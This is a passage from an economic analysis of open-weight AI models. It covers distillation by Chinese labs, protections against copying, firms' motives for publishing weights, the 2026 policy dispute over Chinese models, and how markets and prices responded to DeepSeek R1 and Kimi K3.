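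Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If a follower's computing power quadruples every year, a threefold saving lets it reach a given level log 3/log 4 = 0.79 years sooner, or about nine and a half months. This is an upper limit, because copied answers can replace only part of the training. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but that average can't show how long the lag would have been without copying. Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to the lag, or that its effect would be easy to measure.

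Taboga gives a reason to expect copying to work less well on long tasks. A model trained only on another's answers learns what to do in situations the teacher reached. Once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation the teacher never did, and nothing in its training shows it how to recover. If it has a chance *ε* of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in *T* steps is

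1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

With a 1% chance of error per step, a 10-step task goes wrong about 10% of the time and a 100-step task 63% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning also makes mistakes, but its training has included recovering from them.

This argument applies to a follower that only imitates. In practice, followers use copied answers to get started and then run their own reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the gains come from this second stage, so cutting off access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese laboratories much. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient. Distillation therefore makes catching up more efficient but isn't strictly necessary, and it helps most when a follower enters a field where it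 has little data of its own.

The White House stated in April 2026 that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, and cites the security skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

### What protection costs in sales

A closed developer can make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning, restricting who can use the model or releasing it later. Return to the upgrade that earns $3 million a day until a free match arrives, normally on day 120. The effects on sales and dates in this table are invented:

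| Choice | Days of sales | Revenue per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | 120 | $3.00 million | $360 million |
| Hide the reasoning, losing 2% of sales | 130 | $2.94 million | $382 million |
| Sell only through its own apps, losing half of sales | 180 | $1.50 million | $270 million |
| Release 30 days late; the follower needs the model to copy | 120 | $3.00 million | $360 million |
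| Release 30 days late; the follower doesn't copy | 90 | $3.00 million | $270 million |

Hiding the reasoning is probably the cheapest protection against copying. The steps a model writes before answering are especially useful for training, but most customers pay for the answer. Taboga notes that withholding or summarising these steps raises the cost of copying but not of ordinary use. It does make it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer, and followers can partly get around the restriction. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

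Restricting access has a bigger downside because it also affects honest customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, whose accounts copiers had often exploited. A developer could go further and close its API, so that customers could use its models only through its own apps. Based on the figures in the table, closing the API would pay only if the developer lost less than a third of its sales. Interconnects expects no leading laboratory to take that risk soon.

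Delaying a closed model's release doesn't give the developer longer to sell it before a free model matches it, because the delay postpones the match by at most the same number of days. The developer benefits only if it uses the extra time, for example by having the unreleased model produce training data for its successor. Meanwhile, a closed rival may release first. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that delayed or restricted American releases would set Chinese laboratories back only temporarily, and would hurt the independent ones most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

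All three protections are weaker when followers can learn from an open model instead. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a closed developer may give up sales to protect a model that followers don't need.

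### Why governments might compete harder

Replies to jessicata's post suggested that open models might weaken companies' profit motive but strengthen governments' motive to compete. A government that thinks it is too far behind may decide not to compete. If an open model then brings its researchers close to the frontier, the government may start spending heavily. A company in the same position would also save on training, but it would have to compete with the free model for customers. A government cares less about sales, especially if it believes the first country to gain a large lead will win a lasting military or economic advantage.

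Whether this works depends on how much the release improves the government's chance of gaining that lead. Suppose it values the lead at $500 billion and a programme costs $20 billion. With a 2% chance of success, the programme is worth $10 billion and the government stays out. If an open release raises the chance to 6%, the programme is worth $30 billion and the government goes ahead. But other countries can download the same weights, so a release helps a country catch up more reliably than it helps it pull ahead. If others join the race and the chance rises only to 3%, the programme is worth $15 billion and the government still stays out.

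The replies used China as their example of a country that might give up. That example fits poorly in 2026, because Chinese laboratories now publish most of the strongest open models. China supports its AI companies for reasons beyond their profits. Taboga lists state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing infrastructure, and vouchers for computing power and data. This shows that the government is willing to fund AI, but not that it does so because of open releases.

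Governments can also catch up by copying closed models. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications. The review found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of American models. A government that fears losing its lead may try to slow its rivals instead of spending more on its own AI. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on chips, because copying at scale also requires advanced chips.

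A government grant affects training in the same way as a cost saving. In the example at the start of this section, before the open release, the follower expected to lose $100 million by entering the market, so a grant of slightly more than that would have led it to enter without any open weights. The leader would then have cancelled its upgrade unless its own government contributed at least $150 million.

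## Why developers release weights and why they stop

Some publishers of open-weight models have more reason to continue than others. A chip company that gives models away to sell more chips can keep doing so even if the models themselves earn no money, while a start-up that publishes to attract attention may stop once it has enough customers. A closed developer that knows why its rivals publish can better predict which free models it will compete with.

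### What a publisher gets back

Publishing a finished model costs its developer revenue, because other hosts can then sell the same model. Suppose a developer would earn $200 million by keeping the weights private, but only $50 million from its own hosting service if it published them. It should publish only if it gains more than $150 million elsewhere. Any of these invented gains would be enough:

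| Motive | Gain from publishing | When the publisher would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a complement | A chip company sells $600 million more chips at a 50% margin, earning $300 million | It can already sell every chip it makes |
| Outside improvements | Other people's work on the model adds $180 million to the profit of the firm's own products | Outsiders add little to what its own staff can do |
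| Reputation and hiring | Researchers join who would otherwise have cost $160 million more to attract | It is already well known |
| Cloud sales | Customers who come for the model buy $400 million of other services at a 40% margin, earning $160 million | Customers rent the model from other hosts instead |
| National policy | A government pays $160 million towards open models | The government changes its priorities |

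A complement is something people use together with a product, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. *Open Sourcing GPTs*, by the economist Mahyar Habibi, reviews research on open-source software and finds that most of it gives complements as the main reason companies publish their own code. Companies that buy software have a related motive, because a free alternative lets them avoid depending on a supplier.

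Cloud sales can support the release of weights. Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on its cloud service. IBM does the same with its Granite models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen published by other developers by August 2026. Alibaba and IBM can lose some hosting business to cheaper rivals and still gain if a popular model brings customers to their other services.

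Governments can reward openness through regulation as well as grants. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless the developer charges for the models.

### Faster improvement or revenue now

Habibi models the choice between outside improvements and licence revenue. A technology firm owns an AI model and some of the applications that could use it. If it keeps the model closed, it can sell access to other businesses, but only its own use improves the model. If it publishes, everyone's use improves the model, but the firm can never charge for it again. With *q* for the model's quality and *K* for the computing that each group spends on using it, quality in the next period is

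closed: *q* + *ψK*(own)

open: *q* + *ψK*(own) + *φK*(others)

where *ψ* and *φ* measure how much the firm's and outsiders' computing improve the model. A free rival model also exists, and it improves as outsiders use it.

The firm publishes its model if its lead over the free rival is below a threshold and otherwise keeps it closed. For example, if outside improvements are worth $300 million to the firm's own products and each point of lead in quality brings in $50 million of licence revenue, the firm should publish when its lead is less than six points.

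The threshold also depends on the share of applications the firm owns. A firm with few applications gains little from a better model, so it prefers licence revenue. A firm that owns most of them does most of the improving itself, so it doesn't need outsiders. Firms in between are the most willing to publish, so the relationship between ownership share and willingness to publish is an inverted U.

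A firm that expects to keep its model closed charges less than the price that would maximise its immediate revenue. Customers who find the price too high switch to the free rival and help improve it, which makes the closed model harder to sell later. The firm may therefore charge less than the ceiling in jessicata's formula.

Habibi tested the threshold on 86 models. For every 10 points by which a model led the best open model on a 100-point test of general knowledge, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish its weights. For-profit developers were less likely to publish than others, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, when Meta was still publishing its best models.

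Some evidence also suggests that outsiders respond to a release. After Meta released the first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, language-model researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40% to 140% compared with that of programmers on unrelated projects. Interest in language models was already growing quickly, so LLaMA may not have caused all of the increase. The motive also depends on the extra work improving Meta's own products, which the study didn't measure.

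In Habibi's model, both small and large firms find it worthwhile to develop a better AI model when the best free one is weak. When the free one is strong, only large firms do, because they can use the new model in many of their own products. This supports the earlier conclusion that open releases discourage newcomers first. But the result depends partly on the assumption that developing a new model costs more as the best free model improves. For a follower that can start from published weights, the cost may fall instead.

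### Publishing to catch up

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models several teams racing to make scientific progress, without prices or customers. Each team cares only about its position relative to its best rival. A team that publishes gains from outsiders' contributions, a better reputation and easier hiring, but its rivals gain too. It should publish if its own gain is larger than the rise in its best rival's position.

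Suppose the leader has 100 points and the second team has 80. If the second team publishes, it gains 5 points and the leader learns enough to gain 2, so the gap falls from 20 to 17. If the leader publishes, it gains 5 but the second team gains 10, so the gap falls to 15. Only the second team should publish. In general, teams far behind have the most reason to publish, because leaders have little to learn from them.

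In the model, each team's gain from a release is fixed, regardless of what other teams publish. In practice, a fifth open model of similar quality probably attracts less attention than the first, so a laggard may have less reason to publish as more laggards do.

A closed developer can watch for two different signs that a publisher may stop releasing weights freely. In Habibi's model, a publisher may start charging if it pulls far ahead of other open models. In the race model, a publisher has more to lose by sharing if it catches up with the closed leaders.

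### Keeping customers who build on the model

Many companies adapt AI models and build products on them, as Cursor does for programmers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Fasheng Xu and three colleagues, current version November 2026) calls such a company a deployer and examines how a developer's openness affects whether the deployer stays with that developer.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the incumbent's AI model. In the second period, an entrant offers another AI model at the low fee, and the deployer either switches or stays. Openness covers an AI model's weights, documentation and tools, and permission to modify it.

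If *r* is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, *w* the incumbent's fee, *η* its openness and *c* a measure of how costly adaptation is, the deployer's first-period effort is

*Q* = (1 + *η*)(*r* − *w*) / (2*c*).

A lower fee or greater openness therefore leads the deployer to do more with the model. This effort gives it experience, which makes the incumbent's next model cheaper to adapt by a factor of 1 + *kQ*, where *k* is the strength of learning. But the incumbent's published tools and information also make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + *η*. In the second period, the incumbent matches the entrant's low fee and both are fully open, so the deployer stays if

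*kQ* ≥ *η*.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open and let the deployer leave in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but limit openness enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer gains more experience and stays even if the incumbent is fairly open.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its own examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5:

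| Strength of learning (*k*) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period effort | Second-period effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1, on the entrant's model |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent chooses Harvest, because to keep the deployer it would have to be so closed that it would lose more in first-period fees than it would earn later. When *k* reaches about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops sharply. As *k* increases further, openness rises gradually because experience ties the deployer more closely to the incumbent. Above about 0.24, experience is valuable enough for the incumbent to cut its fee, and openness jumps.

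Harvest works only while the incumbent controls the price of its service. It may have that control if customers want its own managed version of the model. Otherwise, competing hosts of the published weights would push the price down.

In this analysis, the quality of the underlying AI models is fixed, and developers don't decide whether to train better ones. The analysis therefore helps explain when a company would release the weights of a finished model, but not whether an open release makes the next training run worth paying for.

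### When governments require openness

A law requiring full openness would change nothing under Harvest and would raise total welfare under Defend. Under Dominate it can do harm, because the incumbent cuts its fee only when it expects to keep the deployer. Full openness makes keeping the deployer impossible, so the incumbent raises its fee again.

In the last row of the table, such a law would cut first-period effort from 5.4 to 3.1 and raise second-period effort from 13.6 to 14.1. Welfare, which the paper measures as company profits plus the benefit to users, would fall by 13.0 in the first period and rise by 8.4 in the second, for a total loss of about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

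This example shows the trap only within a narrow range. Learning has to be stronger than about 0.257, and the analysis applies only up to 0.267. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience helps it adapt other companies' models, as general skill in testing AI products probably would.

If the government pays part of the deployer's fee, some incumbents switch from Defend to Harvest and become more open. Others switch from Dominate to Defend, raise their fee by more than the subsidy and become less open.

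*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the developer ignore the rule and pay a penalty. A general-purpose developer chooses how open its model will be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a specialist company then improves the model for a particular use. The two bargain over how to share the revenue. Greater openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, but the developer gives up some revenue in return for a better reputation.

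Without regulation, developers of strong models tend to keep them closed, because such models sell well without a specialist's improvements. A regulator can set a threshold *t* for counting as open and a penalty *P* for falling below it. A developer that would otherwise stay closed complies only if

*P* ≥ *t* × [(*d* − *e* − *h*) × *a*₁ + *a*₀],

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, *d* is the developer's share of the revenue, *e* is the reputational reward for openness and *h* is the cost of hosting. With a threshold of 0.5, a half share of the revenue, a reputational reward of 0.1 and a hosting cost of 0.01, a model whose performance stays at 1 needs a penalty of about 0.70. If its performance is 5, the penalty has to be about 3.5.

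A penalty that is too small leaves a strong model closed and only costs its developer money. A very strict threshold with a heavy penalty can lead the developer to withdraw the model. Between these extremes, regulation can benefit both the developer and the specialist if the model is weak, because the specialist improves it greatly. If the model is strong, the specialist gains at the developer's expense.

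Qiu and colleagues take the model's initial performance as given, so they don't calculate how a rule would affect training. But a developer that expected to lose licence revenue after finishing a strong model would have less reason to train it.

### Changes of course since 2025

Companies have switched between open and closed releases often enough to allow a rough test of these ideas. In the simplest case, OpenAI published gpt-oss under a permissive licence but kept its strongest models closed. Other developers already offered free models of similar strength, so OpenAI could not have charged much for gpt-oss. This fits both Habibi's threshold and Qiu and colleagues' finding that developers open their weaker models.

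Alibaba follows a similar pattern. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Smaller open models can bring developers to Alibaba's cloud, where they can pay for the flagship when they need it. Closed developers can't assume that Alibaba's strongest model will become free just because its earlier ones did.

Meta switched from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then back to open weights with Muse Spark Open on 15 October. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release as a reversal. The open model is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

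Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company wants everyone to have access to the best models and be free to run them anywhere, including at home on two Apple desktop computers. It also presents open releases as a way to advance safety research. The announcement gives no commercial reason, but Habibi's economic model offers a plausible one, because it predicts that companies in Meta's apparent situation will publish. Meta owns many products that could use a better model, and it claims to lead only among American open models, which suggests that it had little or no lead over the best Chinese ones.

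The same theory explains what Meta did in April less well. Meta owned the same products then, so for the theory to hold, either its lead over open models must have been larger or it must have valued licence revenue more highly. Meta may simply have changed its mind about how useful outside improvements were.

Muse Spark Open also has a restricted licence. Meta says its limited commercial terms let many developers use the model free. For companies outside those terms, the model lowers the price of closed models less than an unrestricted one would. A forecast of the next release should therefore include its likely licence as well as its date and quality.

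Moonshot is the hardest case for Habibi's model to explain. The model predicts that Moonshot would keep its weights and sell access, because it is a start-up with few products of its own and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight field. Moonshot did this for only twelve days before releasing the weights. The race model explains the release better, because Moonshot still trails the closed leaders and can gain more from attention and outside work than those leaders can gain from studying its weights.

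Moonshot is also short of computing capacity, so it may lose less revenue by publishing its weights than would be expected from its lead. Suppose customers want $200 million of service from a company that can supply only $80 million. If the company publishes its weights, other hosts can serve the remaining $120 million, which it couldn't have sold anyway, though competition may still lower the price it charges. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve everyone, it will have more reason to keep its weights private.

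### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

A government could also stop a rival's free models from reaching customers. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The Trump administration had also weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

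Start-ups were among the first to object to a ban on Chinese open-weight AI. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 of them, warned that a ban would destroy hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). Its members had an obvious interest in keeping their costs down. The association's director told Bloomberg that companies relied on open models from around the world, not just China (ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

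On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter defending open weights. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, as the letter is titled, calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques important to AI innovation. According to Fortune (2026), Huang said that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, speed up innovation and support national sovereignty, but that the world also needs closed frontier models.

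The signatories had commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open or closed models, and Microsoft rents out computing power for both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google soon joined, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

Amodei responded on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. In Anthropic's statement, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

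On safety, he worried that developers can't easily add safeguards to open models or monitor how people use them, so the models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also feared that authoritarian governments might build stronger AI than the United States. The Next Web (2026) reported that he asked for controls on chip exports, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

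These measures would also help Anthropic commercially, whatever the reasons behind them. Export controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese rivals. Compulsory tests would add a cost to every release, and a company that sells its model can recover that cost more easily than one that gives it away.

In Habibi's model, a firm with a small lead over open models gains from a stronger open community, while a firm with a large lead gains from a weaker one and has a reason to lobby against it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial positions both fit the second case, but OpenAI signed the letter, so a company's lead doesn't reliably predict its public position. Signing a letter also requires little of a company, and Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies' support was genuine.

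At the end of July, the dispute had produced a broad industry position, but the administration and Congress were still working out how to respond. The dispute didn't stop Chinese releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

### How a possible ban enters the forecast

A ban would affect a closed developer's revenue only in countries that enforced it, and only if no other free model were equally good. Take the earlier upgrade from $10 to $13 of daily value, which costs $250 million and sells to a million customers for 100 days. Suppose a Chinese open model is worth $11, the best American one is worth $9, and 60% of the customers are in the United States:

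| | No ban | US ban |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue with the upgrade | $200 million | $320 million |
| Revenue from the present model | $0 | $60 million |
| Return on the upgrade | $200 million | $260 million |
| Return minus training cost | −$50 million | $10 million |

The ban makes the upgrade barely worth training. It adds $120 million to the developer's revenue if the developer upgrades, but it would add $60 million even if the developer kept its present model. The ban therefore raises the return on the upgrade by $60 million. If the Chinese model were worth less than $10, the ban would raise revenue without raising the return on the upgrade.

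The developer has to decide before it knows whether the ban will happen. If *p* is the chance of a ban, the expected return is $200 million plus *p* × $60 million, so the developer should train only if *p* is at least 83%. A small chance of a ban would change the decision only if the upgrade was already close to breaking even.

A ban could also give a closed developer more time before it faced a free rival. By Raschka's measure, the lag for American customers in December 2026 would have been nearly six months without Chinese models, instead of three. This advantage would shrink if American publishers caught up.

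American companies that release weights might release fewer if Chinese models were removed from the American market. In Habibi's model, a company keeps its model closed if it is far enough ahead of the best free alternative. Removing the Chinese models would increase the American companies' lead over the remaining free models, so some might start charging for theirs. They might release more if the government paid them to replace the Chinese models.

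Closed models face political risk too. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Washington pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Even if a ban on Chinese models were certain, a 10% chance that the government would block the developer's own upgrade for the whole 100 days would cut the expected return from $260 million to $234 million, and the developer would no longer train the upgrade.

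## What investors and developers did after major open releases

DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026 both came close enough to the frontier that share prices fell after each release. The leading closed developers still went on to earn more and buy more computing power, although they cut the prices of many models.

### Revenue, company value and training budgets

A developer's revenue, market value and training spending can move in different directions. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, spends $4 billion on serving customers and $4 billion on training, and makes a $2 billion profit. A strong free model appears, and the developer cuts its prices by 20%. Use of its models then rises by 40%, partly because the whole market is growing. Revenue rises to $11.2 billion, but serving costs rise to $5.6 billion. If the developer also raises its training spending to $4.5 billion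 to stay ahead, the profit that shareholders care about falls from $2 billion to $1.1 billion.

Market value also depends on profits expected many years away. Taboga notes that in the days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot was reportedly planning a stock-market listing at about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual recurring revenue, so most of that valuation reflects what investors hope it will earn later. A falling share price therefore can't show whether investors expect lower revenue, higher costs or less training.

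### How share prices moved

Taboga compared share prices around the two releases, measuring each change from the close of trading on the first date to the close on the last:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
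| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The broad US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses. Taboga interprets the first fall as a reaction to news about demand for computing. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and charged less than a twentieth as much per token as OpenAI did for o1-preview. If other laboratories could train and serve frontier models that cheaply, they would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed.

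Moonshot made no such claim for Kimi K3. Running a standard set of tests with it cost 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a useful saving but doesn't suggest a new way of producing AI. Taboga therefore interprets the second fall as a reaction to another supplier entering at existing prices. Zhipu and MiniMax were the most exposed because they sold similar models and had few other businesses. Zhipu also lost its position as the developer of the highest-scoring open-weight model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also train strong models but have many other sources of income. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent fell by less than 2%, and Xiaomi's rose.

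The two episodes are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because no company that mainly sold AI models was publicly traded in January 2025. Investors may have feared for such companies then too. Nvidia's shares traded in both periods, so they are better evidence that investors understood the two releases differently.

Share prices also provide little information about the leading closed developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in July 2026. Futures contracts on their expected value, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but few people trade them, so their prices are a rough guide at best. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell about 4% in October on news of its slower growth.

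### Why the falls don't measure the effect of a release

Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused the losses. Both releases came during earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Some of this news could have pushed prices up and some down, so the effect of a release could have been larger or smaller than the observed fall.

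AI shares can also fall this far without any new model. *Patience on AI* reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 15.5% on 14 October 2026 after bad inflation data (Patience, 2026).

Event studies usually subtract the change expected in a company's share price without the event. A rough way to do this is to subtract the fall in the Nasdaq 100, which leaves Nvidia down 14.0 percentage points in the first period and 1.5 in the second. The first fall is still much larger, but this method can't remove the effect of news that affected chip companies more than others.

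Taboga's choice of dates also makes a large reaction more likely to appear. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, four days before his study period begins. He chose the later dates because commentators reported that prices moved then, after investors had seen early adoption figures and outside analyses. A delayed reaction is plausible, but he still picked days when prices were known to have fallen.

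The period for Kimi K3 ends before its weights were released. They were public by 27 July, according to *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a Chinese analysis of competition between AI companies. Investors were therefore reacting to a new paid service and a promise of free weights, and had not yet seen other hosts compete to sell the same model.

### Prices fell most on the cheaper models

The largest price cut after R1 followed a closed rival's release. 心怡 reports that in June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and that OpenAI then cut o3's price by 80%. R1 had offered a much bigger discount five months earlier. Customers may have seen Gemini as a closer substitute for o3 than R1, though R1 could have added to the pressure to cut prices.

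The cuts came faster in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the prices of new models from June onwards, and 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026) gives those of 22 September. With Taboga's price for Fable 5, they show how far each product line moved, in dollars per million input and output tokens:

| Product line | June or July 2026 | 22 September 2026 | Change in output price |
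|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | −92% |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | −67% |
| Claude Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | −20% |
| Claude Fable | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | None |

OpenAI also introduced a more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same price as Fable. This raised OpenAI's highest output price from $30 to $50 in the two months after Kimi K3's release. This pattern fits the price ceiling, because free models competed more closely with the cheaper products than with the best ones.

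On 30 July, two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80%. This is the most direct evidence that an open-weight developer influenced a closed model's price. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task, and Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse on it than DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI may therefore have been responding to DeepSeek rather than Moonshot.

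*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. 华尔街见闻 attributes the price cuts to pressure from Chinese open-weight models, but also mentions OpenAI's weak growth early in the year and Anthropic's wish to win customers before its listing. Lower costs also contributed. OpenAI said it had made its models more efficient to run, according to *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026).

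Customers had started looking for savings before Kimi K3. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were investigating cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of customers switching "existential and, frankly, escalating." Later, conference speakers credited both open-source models and cheaper closed ones with keeping their costs down, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

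### Revenue kept growing

The leading developers' revenue rose despite lower prices. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, when expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than the widely reported $70 billion, Patience wrote in October, but that was still about twice the February figure. 心怡 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's annualised revenue was already above $60 billion in July. The two companies' combined annualised revenue would therefore reach $100 billion even with the lower figure for OpenAI.

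Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, a quarter that fell mostly after Kimi K3's launch. The slowdown looks smaller in dollars than in percentages. By Patience's figures, quarterly revenue rose by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third.

Mowshowitz mainly blames the slowdown in Anthropic's growth on the quality of its models. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown directly. Nolan's report on Anthropic's third quarter estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without that loss, quarterly growth would have been about five percentage points higher, but growth had fallen by about a hundred points. This calculation leaves out customers who moved some of their work to free models, and nobody has published a figure for them.

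### A release schedule that was already crowded

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3, and Google introduced Gemini 3.6 Flash soon afterwards. Taboga presents these launches as competitive responses. But OpenAI had announced the GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 in the three weeks before Kimi K3. For the three weeks after Kimi K3, Woolf's timeline lists one new model from OpenAI and Anthropic, Opus 5, and the cut to Luna's price.

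As with Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 could at most have brought forward the launch of Opus 5. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though Taboga knows of no public evidence. If the laboratories do, an open release can change when customers get a model without changing how much the developer spends on training.

First place on LMArena, a site where users vote between models, changed hands 21 times in the 39 months to July 2026, according to 心怡. Each leader lasted less than two months on average, but an average over the whole period can't show whether the lead changed more often after R1.

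### What Anthropic told investors

According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that others may copy its models by distillation, which could make its products less distinctive and help competitors launch at lower cost. Competition from free models as such isn't among the seven China-related risks that Zhou picks out. But the warning about copying partly covers it, since a laboratory that saves money by copying Claude can more easily afford to give the result away.

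Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence of how large a loss Anthropic expects. The revenue figures are more informative. Kedrosky (2026) reports in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and that more than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. He doubts that Anthropic can keep charging high prices as other models catch up.

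The second figure overstates the return on upgrading, because it includes sales that older models would have made. It still helps explain why the company would be reluctant to skip a model. *Anthropic招股书曝光* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, in a draft prospectus that leaked in September, that growth in use and revenue depends on a steady series of overlapping releases.

SemiAnalysis drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same filing. It estimates that Anthropic keeps 85% of its revenue from running models after paying the direct costs, and that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much (许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, summarises the discussion). This increase suggests that few existing customers had abandoned Claude. But the filing's full accounts end in June, so they don't cover how customers responded to Kimi K3.

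### Who trained less

Under price pressure, at least one developer, the Chinese start-up 01.AI, stopped pre-training very large models in January 2025, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, described 2025 as a year of commercial elimination for AI models.

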